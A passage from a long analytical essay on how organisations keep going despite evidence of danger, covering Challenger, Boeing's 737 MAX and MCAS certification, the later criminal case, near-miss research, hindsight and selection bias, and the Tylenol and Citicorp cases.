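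The Commission's case is stronger for July 1985 onwards. NASA's rules required Marshall to report the launch constraint, and Marshall apparently did not. The night before the launch, Thiokol's executives left their engineers out of the decision, and Mulloy and Reinartz rang the programme manager about parachutes without mentioning a two-hour dispute over the seals. Mulloy may have been right that no rule required him to mention it, but a manager can follow the rules and still choose not to pass on something his superior would obviously want to know. Hardy's reason for requesting a written recommendation is less clear. He may have wanted a record of how the decision was made, or he may have wanted to make sure that the record showed Thiokol was responsible.

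### Beyond the shuttle

Researchers have since applied Vaughan's idea to hospitals, oil rigs, railways and fire brigades. Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues (2023), in *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance*, searched four databases, found 147 papers and kept 33 on safety in high-risk industries. They sorted the papers' content into seven themes: people growing used to risk, production pressure, badly designed procedures or workplaces, leadership, culture, a lack of bad consequences, and how an organisation responds to early warnings.

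The themes recurred in different jobs. Some train drivers spent whole journeys with warning signals showing, so warnings no longer gave them much information. Some clinicians disconnected monitors before a patient had fully woken, to free the operating room sooner. Production pressure came up in 11 of the 14 papers on health care. Sedlar and colleagues also cite a study of the shuttle programme which found that staff reported fewer anomalies as successful missions accumulated, before the loss of *Challenger* and again before the loss of *Columbia* in 2003.

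The evidence for this is fairly weak. Thirteen of the 33 papers were conceptual articles, which the reviewers did not grade for quality because the usual tools don't suit such work. Many of the others started from an accident or a malpractice claim and looked backwards, so they will find normalization before disasters but can't show how often organisations get used to a deviation and nothing happens. According to one of the reviewed papers, shortcuts rarely lead to serious accidents, which is why people keep taking them.

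The meaning of the term has also drifted. In many of these papers, the deviance is a worker skipping a step that the rules require. By Vaughan's account, people at NASA mostly followed the rules, while the hardware deviated from its design. An organisation can look for skipped steps by auditing its staff against its procedures, but such an audit would have found little wrong with most of NASA's paperwork on the O-rings, because the procedures allowed a manager to accept the damage, sign for it and fly.

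## Classifying a hazard out of review, and delaying after the first crash: Boeing and the 737 MAX

NASA's managers knew about the damage to the shuttle's seals and signed papers accepting it, but few people at Boeing or the FAA closely examined the worst danger in the 737 MAX. Boeing's staff rated a failure of its new flight software, MCAS, as something pilots could handle, presented the software as an addition to an older system, and got the FAA's permission to leave it out of the pilots' manual. After the first crash, Boeing and the FAA let airlines keep flying the plane while Boeing rewrote the software.

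### Why Boeing kept the 737

The fullest account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it in a prosecutorial tone, but they had about 600,000 pages of records and quote Boeing's internal documents at length.

In December 2010 Boeing's European rival Airbus launched the A320neo, whose new engines were expected to burn up to 15 per cent less fuel. Boeing had been considering an all-new plane. James Albaugh, who ran its airliner business, told employees in January 2011 that he saw no compelling case for putting new engines on the 737. That spring the head of American Airlines, which had bought only Boeing planes for more than a decade, reportedly called Boeing's chief executive to say that American was about to order hundreds of jets from Airbus. By the end of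 August Boeing had launched a version of the 737 with new engines and had commitments for 496 planes. One industry analyst put the cost of the update at about $3 billion, against $10 billion for a new plane.

An updated 737 also let airlines keep using their existing 737 pilots. The FAA decides how much training pilots need to move from one version of a plane to the next. Boeing wanted "Level B", which meant a computer course and no simulator time. In December 2011, Boeing promised Southwest Airlines, its first American customer for the MAX, a discount of at least $1 million per plane if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the promise could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million.

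But the credit-rating agency Moody's estimated that Boeing made $12 million to $15 million on each MAX, so a $1 million discount would have cut the profit on Southwest's planes by less than a tenth. A simulator requirement probably mattered more to Boeing because it would have put off other buyers. In February 2015 Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, Mark Forkner, warned the programme's leaders that such a requirement would be "unrecoverable" for some customers, who did not have enough simulators. Boeing had announced in July 2014 that pilots would not need simulator training, two years before the FAA decided whether they would.

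Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, told the committee that Level B was a "design objective", and that goal affected the design. In 2013 an engineer asked for a computed airspeed reading, like the 787's, that pilots could compare with the measured speed. Managers refused because of the cost and because the feature might have led to simulator training.

### How MCAS worked

The new engines were larger, and the 737 sits low to the ground, so Boeing had to mount them higher and further forward. In some manoeuvres this made the nose tend to rise. Boeing added MCAS to push it back down:

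1. An angle-of-attack sensor on the side of the plane measured the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. The plane had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.
2. If the angle was too steep while a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps up, MCAS switched on.
3. MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, which pushed the nose down.
4. The pilot could tilt the stabiliser back with a switch on the control column. If the sensor still gave a high reading five seconds later, MCAS started again.

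If the sensor stuck at a high reading, MCAS undid each of the pilot's corrections. The surest way to stop this was to flip two cut-out switches that removed power from the stabiliser's motor.

MCAS was originally a weaker system. It worked only at high speed, needed a second signal that the plane was manoeuvring hard, and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. Engineers then found that the plane did not meet the FAA's handling requirements near a stall at low speed. Slower air exerts less force on the tail, so the stabiliser has to move further to have the same effect. On 30 March 2016 Teal and Keith Leverkuhn, the programme's general manager, approved a version that also worked at low speed. It could move the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees each time it switched on, about half the available nose-down travel, and no longer needed the second signal.

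Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if part of the system failed. Teal later told the committee that when he approved the change, he did not know that MCAS depended on one sensor or that it could switch on repeatedly. He said he had relied on the programme's engineers, none of whom reported to him. If he was telling the truth, this was structural secrecy, because the person responsible for the design approved the system without knowing about the two features that made it lethal.

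### How the category decided the scrutiny

Aviation regulators require stronger proof of safety for more serious failures. In outline, the rules for airliners are:

| Category of failure | What it would do | How rare it must be |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Give the crew noticeably more work and reduce the safety margin | Less than about 1 in 100,000 flight hours |
| Hazardous | Leave the crew barely able to cope, or seriously injure a few people | Less than about 1 in 10 million flight hours |
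| Catastrophic | Destroy the plane | Less than about 1 in a billion flight hours, and no single fault may cause it |

Boeing rated a false activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major". A system that relies on one sensor can meet the standard for a major failure but not for a catastrophic one. The right rating depended on how fast the pilot corrected the stabiliser, since a false activation would be a nuisance if corrected quickly but could destroy the plane after a long delay. Boeing assumed that pilots would respond in about four seconds, in line with FAA guidance, but it wrote in its own hazard assessments that a delay of more than ten seconds could be catastrophic.

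The test pilot's slow reaction in the 2012 simulator session therefore cast doubt on the hazard category. One slow reaction does not show how often pilots will be slow, but it was a good reason to test more pilots on the same failure. Boeing acknowledged to the FAA in December 2018 that before certification it had not used a simulator to test how a combination of failures leading to a false activation would affect the crew. In a real failure, a bad sensor could also shake the control column and trigger speed and altitude warnings, giving the pilot several other things to think about.

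Boeing also chose words that made MCAS seem less important. In June 2013 employees agreed to describe it outside the company as an addition to Speed Trim, an older system that also moved the stabiliser. According to the minutes, calling MCAS a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". The employees chose the description to reduce scrutiny, which makes it a case of reframing, even though the similarity between the systems made it defensible and every word may have been true.

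On 30 March 2016, hours after Teal and Leverkuhn approved the stronger MCAS, Forkner asked the FAA to let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure could not establish whether anyone at Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

Boeing still had chances to catch the problem. In December 2015 an employee asked whether MCAS was "vulnerable to single AOA [angle of attack] sensor failures". After a test flight in June 2016, an engineer asked whether repeated MCAS activation was a safety issue. A colleague replied that he did not think so, except that a pilot fighting MCAS could end up with the stabiliser far out of position, as later happened on both of the flights that crashed.

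### What Forkner wrote

Forkner's messages show how determined he was to avoid simulator training. In March 2017 he told colleagues that Boeing would go "face to face with any regulator" who tried to require it. That June he persuaded an airline not to use simulators to train its pilots moving to the MAX, and in December he wrote that such efforts saved Boeing "a sick amount of $$$$".

In a November 2016 message that became public three years later, Forkner told a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". He had been flying a MAX simulator and found MCAS switching on at low speed. His lawyer later said that the simulator had been faulty. But if Forkner meant what he wrote, he had described MCAS to the FAA as he understood it, and nobody had told him that it had changed.

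That explains what he had told the FAA before November 2016, but prosecutors focused more on what he did next. They said that he never corrected the FAA's understanding, and that two months later he again asked it to leave MCAS out, saying the system worked only far outside normal flight.

### An alert that did not work

The MAX was supposed to show pilots a message called AOA Disagree if its two angle-of-attack sensors gave different readings. The message was standard equipment, but the software showed it only on planes whose buyers had paid for an optional display, so it did not work on more than 80 per cent of the fleet.

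Boeing missed the error in the alert during a test in July 2015 and discovered it in August 2017, three months after airlines began flying the plane. It decided to wait until 2020 to fix the alert, when it would launch a larger model. Boeing drafted a notice to airlines but never sent it, and the software's supplier wrongly believed that Boeing had told the airlines. Boeing's manual for Lion Air, dated August 2018, described the alert as if it worked. Boeing told neither airlines nor the FAA about the error until after the first crash, more than 14 months after discovering it.

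The FAA later said the plane could have met the agency's safety rules without the alert, but that Boeing had to deliver it in working order once it was in the approved design. It is unclear whether a working alert would have saved anyone. It would not have told pilots about MCAS, but it might have led Lion Air's mechanics to the bad sensor the day before the crash.

### Warnings from the factory

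Ed Pierson, a senior supervisor at Boeing's 737 factory in Renton, Washington, worried about the quality of the work there. In June 2018 he wrote to Scott Campbell, the 737's general manager, about schedule pressure and safety. "Frankly right now all my internal warning bells are going off," he wrote, adding that he was hesitant to put his family on a Boeing plane.

They met five weeks later. Pierson testified that he told Campbell the military would have halted production over problems like these, and that Campbell answered, "The military is not a profit-making organization." Boeing kept increasing production and brought back retired workers to help.

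Only Pierson has described the conversation under oath, so Campbell's answer may have sounded different at the time. Pierson's warnings also have little to do with MCAS, because they were about how Boeing assembled the plane, and better assembly would not have changed the software. His account is better evidence of production pressure, and of how a manager could treat a proposal to stop as unrealistic for a business.

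### Boeing employees as the FAA's inspectors

The FAA does not have enough engineers to check every part of every new aircraft, so American law lets it delegate some checks to employees of the companies it regulates, an arrangement known as *delegated oversight*. At Boeing, these employees were called authorized representatives. Boeing paid them, but they assessed its designs on the FAA's behalf.

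The arrangement makes some sense, because the people who develop a system often understand it better than any outsider. But it fails when they learn something the FAA would want to know and Boeing would rather not disclose. The committee found that at least four authorized representatives knew about the slow reaction in the simulator, and it found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. One agreed to the 2013 plan for describing MCAS. Another raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016 about faulty sensor readings and repeated MCAS activation, but his colleagues dismissed them and he did not take them to the FAA. A representative also accepted the plan to leave the AOA Disagree alert broken until 2020.

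Boeing told the committee that it had not been required to send the FAA the documents recording the simulator result, and the committee accepted that. Boeing therefore had considerable freedom to decide how much of its own evidence the FAA saw.

In November 2016 Boeing surveyed its authorized representatives, and a whistleblower gave the committee the results. Of those who replied, 39 per cent said they had perceived "undue pressure", and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The figures do not show how severe the pressure was or how much of it concerned the MAX, but they are unusually good evidence because Boeing collected them itself before either crash.

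FAA staff had doubts too. In a draft survey from February 2020, 43 per cent of the safety employees who responded said the agency delegated too much, and 56 per cent of those in aircraft certification thought outside influence was affecting safety. They answered after the two crashes, which may have changed how they saw their earlier work. But the committee also describes disputes in which FAA managers overruled their own specialists and sided with Boeing, one over the MAX's rudder cables and another over lightning protection on the 787.

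Besides the problems with delegation, the FAA's offices did not share enough information with one another, and the officials deciding on training knew less about MCAS than those reviewing the flight controls. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA did not do its own detailed analysis of MCAS or fully understand it until January 2019, after the first crash.

### The first crash and the warning to pilots

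On 28 October 2018 a mechanic fitted a second-hand angle-of-attack sensor to a Lion Air MAX in Bali. The sensor gave false readings, and on the next flight MCAS began pushing the nose down. An off-duty pilot in the spare cockpit seat recognised the problem and told the crew to use the cut-out switches. They landed safely in Jakarta. In the maintenance log, the captain reported several warnings but not the stabiliser's movements or the use of the switches.

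The next morning the same plane took off as Lion Air flight 610, with a different crew. MCAS switched on more than 20 times. Thirteen minutes after take-off, the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

Within ten days of the first crash, Boeing and the FAA had reminded pilots how to respond if a bad sensor caused the stabiliser to move by itself, but neither mentioned MCAS. The FAA had named the system in a draft of its directive and then deleted the name. Boeing described MCAS to airlines on 10 November, after they had begun asking about it.

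### Fifteen more crashes

In December 2018 the FAA estimated that if Boeing never fixed MCAS, the MAX could have 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, killing more than 2,900 people.

To turn that into a yearly rate, suppose the fleet would remain in service for 30 to 45 years:

15 ÷ 45 ≈ 0.33 crashes a year

15 ÷ 30 = 0.5 crashes a year

That is one crash every two or three years. If the risk had been spread evenly over time, the chance of a crash in the 132 days between the two actual accidents would have been 11 to 17 per cent.

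But most of the planes did not exist yet, so the risk in those first months should have been lower. A rate per plane takes account of this. Boeing had more than 3,600 orders when the FAA certified the MAX. If each of those planes flew for 25 years, the fleet would fly for 90,000 plane-years, so 15 crashes would mean one per 6,000 plane-years. About 300 planes, on average, were flying between the accidents, and the chance of a crash was then roughly

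300 × (132 ÷ 365) ÷ 6,000 ≈ 0.018

or about 2 per cent.

This may help explain why officials saw the estimate of 15 crashes and still let the plane fly. The danger was intolerable over decades, but Boeing expected to finish the new software within months, and on these figures the chance of avoiding another crash until then was about 98 per cent. Pilots also now had instructions, which should have lowered the risk further.

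Still, 2 per cent was far above the risk the FAA would normally accept when certifying a new plane. At 3,000 flight hours per plane each year, one crash per 6,000 plane-years is one per 18 million flight hours, which is more than 50 times the limit for a catastrophic failure.

The estimate also fit poorly with what had already happened. By the time of the Lion Air crash, Boeing had delivered about 250 MAXs over 17 months, or perhaps 180 plane-years of flying. At one crash per 6,000 plane-years, the chance of a crash so early was about 3 per cent. Lion Air might have been unlucky, or the true risk might have been many times higher than the estimate. One crash was not enough to tell which, but the second possibility was likely enough that nobody should have relied on the 2 per cent figure.

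### Why the planes kept flying

The FAA repeatedly said it did not have the data to justify grounding the MAX. That put the burden of proof on anyone who thought the plane was unsafe, as NASA had put it on Thiokol's engineers the night before *Challenger* flew.

A draft of an internal FAA review, dated 8 February 2019, found that Boeing had complied with the rules when it certified MCAS, although some assumptions, such as the one about pilots' reactions, looked doubtful. It called for no corrective action. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) wrote instead, in a fact sheet for a bill to reform certification, that relying on one sensor contradicted an FAA requirement. Both judgments may be understandable, because relying on one sensor was acceptable if a false activation was only a "major" failure. A reviewer who accepted Boeing's category would therefore find no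 violation.

Some senior people also seem to have lacked the relevant facts. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told the committee in December 2019 that he was not familiar with the details of the 15-crash estimate. He also did not know about the 2012 simulator result, although a congressional hearing had made it public five weeks earlier.

In January 2019 Boeing was still trying to limit training, arguing that pilots needed only printed material about MCAS. The FAA warned on 1 March that this might not be enough, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed nine days later.

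The instructions to pilots had been the main protection while Boeing worked on the software, and flight 302 showed how weak they were. The plane's left sensor failed soon after take-off, and MCAS began pushing the nose down. According to Ethiopia's accident investigators, the crew flipped the cut-out switches. But the stabiliser was already badly out of position, and at that speed the forces on it were too great for them to move it back by hand. They then seem to have restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The plane crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people.

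The advice was therefore not enough if the crew followed it too late or at too high a speed. At the crash rate implied by the FAA's estimate, the chance of two crashes in the MAX's first 290 or so plane-years was about 1 in 900. The two crashes are strong evidence that the estimate was too low, though a careful official could have suspected this after the first.

China, the European Union and Canada grounded the plane before the FAA, which did so on 13 March after identifying similarities between the two flights.

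### Maintenance, crews and honest error

Boeing had some grounds for saying that others were also at fault. Indonesia's final accident report listed nine contributing factors (Molloy, 2019, *Lion Air Flight 610*), which Euronews (2019) summarised as a combination of design flaws, inadequate training and maintenance problems. The Florida company that had rebuilt Lion Air's sensor later lost its FAA repair licence. Lion Air's mechanic supplied photographs to prove he had tested the sensor, but investigators found that the photographs showed a different plane. If the previous crew had reported what the stabiliser had done, the pilots of flight 610 might have known how to respond.

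Some critics have also faulted the pilots. American and French investigators complained that Ethiopia's final report, published in December 2022, said too little about the crew's performance. The first officer had only 207 hours on the 737, and the captain had not trained on his airline's MAX simulator. But the captain had more than 5,500 hours on 737s, and both Lion Air pilots had more than 4,000. Chesley Sullenberger, who landed an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009, told Congress that pilots must be able to handle emergencies, but that manufacturers should not build planes with traps in them.

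These failings help explain why a sensor broke and why the crews did not recover, but not why one broken sensor could repeatedly push an airliner's nose down. Designers are supposed to allow for sensor failures and mechanics' mistakes. The Indonesian investigators also said that MCAS relied too heavily on a single sensor. In the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019), Jeffrey Guzzetti, a former head of the FAA's accident investigation division, said their report confirmed failures by both Boeing and the FAA.

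The design was fairly easy to improve. After the Indonesian report, Boeing said that the new MCAS would switch on only if both sensors agreed, would respond only once to a false reading, and could always be overcome by a pilot using the control column. In January 2020 Boeing also recommended the simulator training it had spent years trying to avoid.

The financial losses suggest that Boeing's people misjudged the danger rather than knowingly hid it. By January 2020 the crashes had cost Boeing nearly $19 billion, almost 50 times the most it could have owed Southwest under the training clause. A company that understood MCAS and cared only about money would have paid for the simulators. The engineers also repeatedly recorded the simulator result in documents their colleagues could read, which would be unlikely if they were trying to conceal it.

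But some of Boeing's employees did conceal things. They knew the FAA would ask more questions if they called MCAS new, so they chose their words to avoid this. They also kept delivering planes with a broken alert without telling the airlines. The evidence fits people who believed the plane was safe and saw regulators' questions mainly as a threat to the schedule. That belief made it easier to withhold information, which left fewer outsiders able to tell them they were wrong.

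### The criminal case

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the FAA, but agreed to defer prosecution for three years. Boeing paid $2.5 billion, most of it to compensate airlines, and promised to improve its compliance with anti-fraud laws. The department attributed the deception to two technical pilots and said senior managers had not facilitated it.

Forkner was the only person prosecutors charged. They accused him of defrauding Boeing's customers by misleading the FAA about MCAS. His lawyers said he was a scapegoat and that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the redesign. In March 2022 a federal jury in Texas acquitted him. The verdict means prosecutors had not proved beyond reasonable doubt that he intended to defraud. It did not establish that the FAA had received accurate information, or settle whether someone else at Boeing should have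 provided it.

The victims' families challenged the 2021 agreement. Their lawyer, Paul Cassell, writes in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026) that Judge Reed O'Connor ruled in 2022 that prosecutors had violated the families' rights by not consulting them, but decided in 2023 that he could offer no remedy. That year O'Connor also said that Boeing's offence could count as the deadliest corporate crime in American history. (The tobacco judgment was a civil one.)

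In May 2024, four months after a panel blew out of another MAX in flight, the department concluded that Boeing had breached the agreement. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but O'Connor rejected the terms. A year later, under a new administration, the department dropped its demand for a guilty plea and made a non-prosecution agreement with Boeing. According to Newsmax's *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026), Boeing agreed to a new fine of $243.6 million, another $444.5 million for the families and $455 million for its compliance, safety and quality programmes. On Moody's estimate of Boeing's profit, the fine equals what the company made on 16 to 20 MAXs.

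Yamat reports in *Families of plane crash victims ask US appeals court* that the government justified settling by arguing that a jury might acquit Boeing, which would then escape any further punishment. Forkner's acquittal made that risk credible. Boeing's lawyer said more than 60 families supported the deal, while 31 asked the appeals court to revive the case.

O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025. He thought the agreement failed to hold Boeing accountable but said he had no authority to block it. On 31 March 2026 three appeal judges unanimously upheld the dismissal, according to WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026). Unlike the tobacco companies, Boeing has therefore never stood trial, and no judge or jury has decided what its executives knew.

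## What the four cases have in common and how far they can be generalised

The four cases differ in how good the evidence was, who held it, why stopping was hard and what finally forced a change.

| | Tobacco | Vioxx | *Challenger* | 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How certain was the evidence? | Strong by the late 1950s | Suggestive in 2000, fairly strong by April 2002 | Clear that the joint was faulty, unclear how likely it was to fail | One slow reaction in a simulator, then a crash |
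| Who held it? | Company scientists and lawyers, as well as outside researchers | Merck and the FDA, but at first only Merck for the Alzheimer's deaths | Engineers and managers at Thiokol and NASA | Some Boeing staff, including FAA representatives |
| Main response | Suppression and manufactured doubt | Reframing | Normalization of deviance | Reframing, then delay |
| Main pressure | Lawsuits and the survival of the business | Competition with Celebrex | Launch schedule and budget | Competition with Airbus, and the cost of pilot training |
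| Could outsiders have found the hazard alone? | Yes for disease, with more difficulty for nicotine | Yes, but only after years of sales | Almost certainly not | Probably not before the first crash |
| What forced action? | Lawsuits and leaked papers | A trial against placebo | The loss of the shuttle | A second crash |

None of these organisations stopped when it first had evidence of danger. Each could at first plausibly read that evidence as harmless, though the tobacco companies soon could not. In every case, stopping was certain to hurt the organisation immediately, while the harm from continuing was uncertain and would fall mostly on people who had no part in the decision.

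Merck was the only one that stopped because of its own research, on the advice of the trial's safety board.

Competition had different effects in different industries. The tobacco companies agreed not to compete on health, so the firms with the best reason to expose each other kept quiet. Merck had no such protection, but the warnings of Celebrex salespeople didn't take Vioxx off the market, perhaps because doctors discounted what a rival's salespeople told them. Airbus could not have given a similar warning about Boeing's MCAS, because it had no way of knowing how the system worked.

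NASA had no shareholders and still flew with a joint it knew to be faulty, so removing the profit motive would not by itself remove production pressure. (Thiokol did have a large contract to protect.)

Outside oversight was weak in a different way in each case. No federal agency had general authority over cigarettes during the decades of denial, and nobody outside NASA could ground the shuttle. The FDA had to negotiate with Merck over the label. The FAA could have grounded the MAX at any time, but it relied partly on Boeing's employees for its information.

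### What people believed and what they told others

The amoral calculator knows about the danger and hides it, while Vaughan's sincere believer sees no serious danger and so has nothing to hide. Both accounts assume that whether people are honest about a product depends on whether they believe it is safe. That assumption was wrong in at least one of the four cases, and perhaps two.

The tobacco companies fit the calculator model best, because the courts found that executives who denied the danger knew about it, even if a few people such as Clarence Little believed the denials.

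NASA is the best example of sincere error, at least until July 1985. Its managers later kept quiet about the launch constraint and Thiokol's objections, which is harder to explain as sincere error. But in both cases they seem more likely to have thought the argument was over than to have expected to lose the shuttle.

The record on Merck supports both explanations. Merck deliberately withheld the Alzheimer's analysis and trained its salespeople to dodge questions, yet even Krumholz, a witness against the company, concluded that people there believed in the drug. The clinical trial that led Merck to withdraw Vioxx also suggests that the company was sincere. A long comparison with placebo was the surest way to expose a heart risk, so a company certain of that risk would have had good reason to avoid one. However, Merck wanted a new use for the drug and may have judged the gamble worthwhile.

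Boeing's staff seem to have sincerely misjudged how dangerous MCAS was. But some of them also knowingly concealed the hazard from the regulator by describing MCAS in a way meant to attract fewer questions.

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) draw lessons for AI developers from past disasters in *Unsafe at any AUC*. They advise investigators to assume that the people running a system acted in good faith, but they also write that business pressure led Boeing to suppress many safety activities on the MAX. By their account, Boeing argued to regulators that the system's good record in a military tanker, the KC-46, was enough evidence, although the MAX version had important differences. An engineer could have made that argument honestly. Good faith is a sensible starting assumption when judging what people thought about a hazard, but their statements should still be checked.

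The distinction also affects which penalties might work. A fine for withholding information from a regulator might deter even people who expect no accident, because they usually know when they are withholding it.

### Near misses that feel like successes

Sincere error needs a separate explanation, since the shuttle's managers became more comfortable as the damage accumulated. Psychologists have tried to reproduce something like this in experiments on near misses. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) defines a near miss as a good outcome that depended on chance. The Lion Air flight on the evening before the first MAX crash comes close to this definition, since it landed safely because an off-duty pilot happened to be on board.

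Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, first asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a success, a near miss or a failure, depending on the version. Participants rated the near-miss manager, who had avoided failure only by luck, about as highly as the successful one, and rated both quite differently from the one who had failed.

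In a second set of studies, participants chose between a safer and a riskier course in a simulated mission. In one of Dillon and Tinsley's experiments, both groups received the same data about failures, and one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. People with near-miss information were more likely to take the riskier course. They apparently felt less at risk, although they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. That would help explain how an engineer could cite an alarming probability of failure and still feel comfortable.

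Is it wrong to feel safer after a safe outcome? Not entirely, because a safe outcome is some evidence of safety. The shuttle's record shows how little it can be worth. Before *Challenger*'s last flight, NASA had launched 24 shuttles without losing one. If the true risk was 1 in 100 per flight, as Feynman found that working engineers believed, the chance of such a run was

0.99²⁴ ≈ 0.79

At the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000, the probability of a clean record was almost 1. The clean record was therefore only about 1.3 times as likely if the managers were right. Someone who first thought the two figures equally likely should have ended at odds of about 56 to 44 in the managers' favour, which is little reason for confidence. This calculation also leaves out the burnt O-rings. Such damage was more likely if the joint was dangerous, so a flight that returned with a burnt ring could reasonably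 have raised an engineer's estimate of the risk.

The same research group has found the effect repeatedly. OHS Online's *Study Finds Disaster Near-Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* (2011) reports that professional risk experts and members of the public took fewer precautions after near misses with floods or hurricanes. The 2012 paper extended the tests to oil rigs in the path of a storm.

But the effect depends on the kind of near miss. In an experiment in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2015), participants faced a hurricane threat. Those who knew of an earlier near miss that had done no harm were less likely to protect themselves than those who had no such information or who knew of a near miss with obvious bad effects. The harmless near miss had made people more optimistic, and this optimism accounted for their choices.

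This finding doesn't fit the shuttle case well. A burnt O-ring is an obvious bad effect, and engineers examined damaged rings after almost every flight in 1985. If visible damage normally keeps people alert, the experiments cannot fully explain why NASA and Thiokol stopped being alarmed. Vaughan's cycle of analysis and formal acceptance probably explains more, because it led engineers to treat frightening damage as something they had predicted.

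The near-miss studies have other limitations. Someone who spends an hour on an imaginary mission is in a very different position from a manager who has months to decide, colleagues to consult and a career at stake. Most of the studies also come from one small group of researchers. An exception is Kirshner (2021), *Construal level theory and risky decision making following near‐miss events*. Its four studies supported the idea that people who think in concrete detail forgive near misses more easily because they pay less attention to how often such things end badly. But the theory behind this idea is in doubt. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, in which many laboratories tested the theory together, reported "limited evidence" for its predictions. One of the effects was 0.006 standard deviations, which is practically zero. So the near-miss effect may be real, but the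 reason for it remains unsettled.

According to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*, Peter Madsen and his colleagues studied a database of anomalies on NASA's unmanned flights from 1989 to 2010. They found that NASA recognised more near misses when its leaders stressed safety and the importance of the project. Important projects may also attract more careful staff, so the leaders' emphasis may not fully explain the difference. Still, the finding suggests that an organisation's tolerance of near misses can change.

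### Cases chosen because they ended badly

The main objection to learning from these four cases is that they are well known because they ended badly. Tinsley writes that many, perhaps most, man-made disasters follow near misses. Even if that is true, a manager still can't use it to judge how worried to be about a near miss, because, like many studies of normalization, it starts from the disasters.

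In a hypothetical set of 1,000 projects, 10 end in disaster, and 9 of those 10 had a near miss first. How well a near miss predicts disaster depends on how many of the other 990 projects also had one.

| Projects with a near miss | Disasters among them | Disasters among the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 9 of 300 (3 per cent) | 1 of 700 (0.14 per cent) |
| 900 | 9 of 900 (1 per cent) | 1 of 100 (1 per cent) |

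In the first row, a near miss is a valuable warning because the risk of disaster is about 20 times as high after one, although 97 per cent of near misses are not followed by a disaster. In the second row, a near miss gives no warning at all. An investigator who examined only the ten disasters would find nine ignored near misses in either case.

Successful projects also have warning signs. NASA's rovers *Spirit* and *Opportunity* landed on Mars in January 2004 and worked for years. Space Grant's *Learning From NASA Mishaps* lists an airbag failure and a parachute failure months before launch, and a possible short circuit in a cable cutter only days before. The Space Review reports that members of the team privately admitted how close they had come to failing. If either rover had crashed, a commission would have found test failures and a rush to meet the launch date, and the account would have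 resembled those of the other cases.

Knowing the outcome also distorts how people read a single case. By the regression estimate, *Challenger*'s joints had roughly an 87 per cent chance of holding even at 31°F. If the shuttle had landed safely, few people would now know about Roger Boisjoly's warnings, and Mulloy might have cited the flight as proof that cold did not matter, but the decision to launch would have been just as bad. The best protection against hindsight is to ask what a person could have inferred from the documents available on a given date, as Ross and his colleagues tried to do for Vioxx.

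Selection can also make organisations look better than they are. Lawsuits and official inquiries opened the files in all four cases. An organisation that quietly fixed a hazard would usually leave no such public record, but neither would one that hid a hazard successfully, especially if the harm was spread thinly among common illnesses. Nobody knows which group is larger. The four cases can therefore show how an organisation comes to carry on despite evidence of danger, but not how often this happens.

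### Tylenol and the Citicorp tower

In the autumn of 1982, seven people in the Chicago area died after taking Tylenol capsules that somebody had laced with cyanide. Within a week of the first death, Tylenol's maker, Johnson & Johnson, recalled about 31 million bottles across the United States, worth around $100 million. Business schools have taught the case ever since as a model of how to behave.

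But Johnson & Johnson had very little to hide. Doctors and local officials had found the cyanide, and the whole country knew about it before the national recall. Nobody could interpret the cyanide as harmless, and the poisoner was apparently an outsider, so the company could withdraw the capsules without admitting that it had made a dangerous product. It was slower to deal with the remaining risk that someone could tamper with the capsules. It put them back on sale in tamper-resistant packaging and stopped selling them only in 1986, after another woman had died from a poisoned one.

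The Citicorp Center is a better counterexample, because the evidence came from the tower's own structural engineer, William LeMessurier. The 59-storey tower in Manhattan stands on columns at the middle of its sides instead of at the corners. In 1978, a year after it opened, LeMessurier recalculated the effect of diagonal winds. A student's question had started him thinking about the design, and he had also learned that the builders had bolted joints he had expected them to weld. He concluded that a storm New York could expect about once in 16 years might bring the tower down if a power cut disabled the device that damped its swaying.

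LeMessurier told the bank and the city, though he could have said nothing. Welders reinforced the joints at night for about two months. Officials planned an evacuation but hid the danger from the people who worked in the tower or lived near it. In early September a hurricane approached the coast and then turned out to sea. The public learned the story in 1995, when Joe Morgenstern told it in *The New Yorker*.

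Acting was easier in this case than at Merck or Boeing. The repair cost little compared with the building, and the bank could stay open during the work without losing customers to a competitor. LeMessurier had designed the structure himself, so the calculation did not have to pass through layers of managers to reach someone who could act on it.

Even so, he and the bank concealed the hazard while they fixed it, and the public did not learn of it for 17 years. Secrecy may have prevented a panic, but it also meant that thousands of people bore a risk without being asked and that other engineers could not learn from the mistake. An organisation that corrects a danger has not necessarily been honest about it, so researchers studying how well organisations behave should count correction and honesty separately.

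### Car recalls and the advantage of going second

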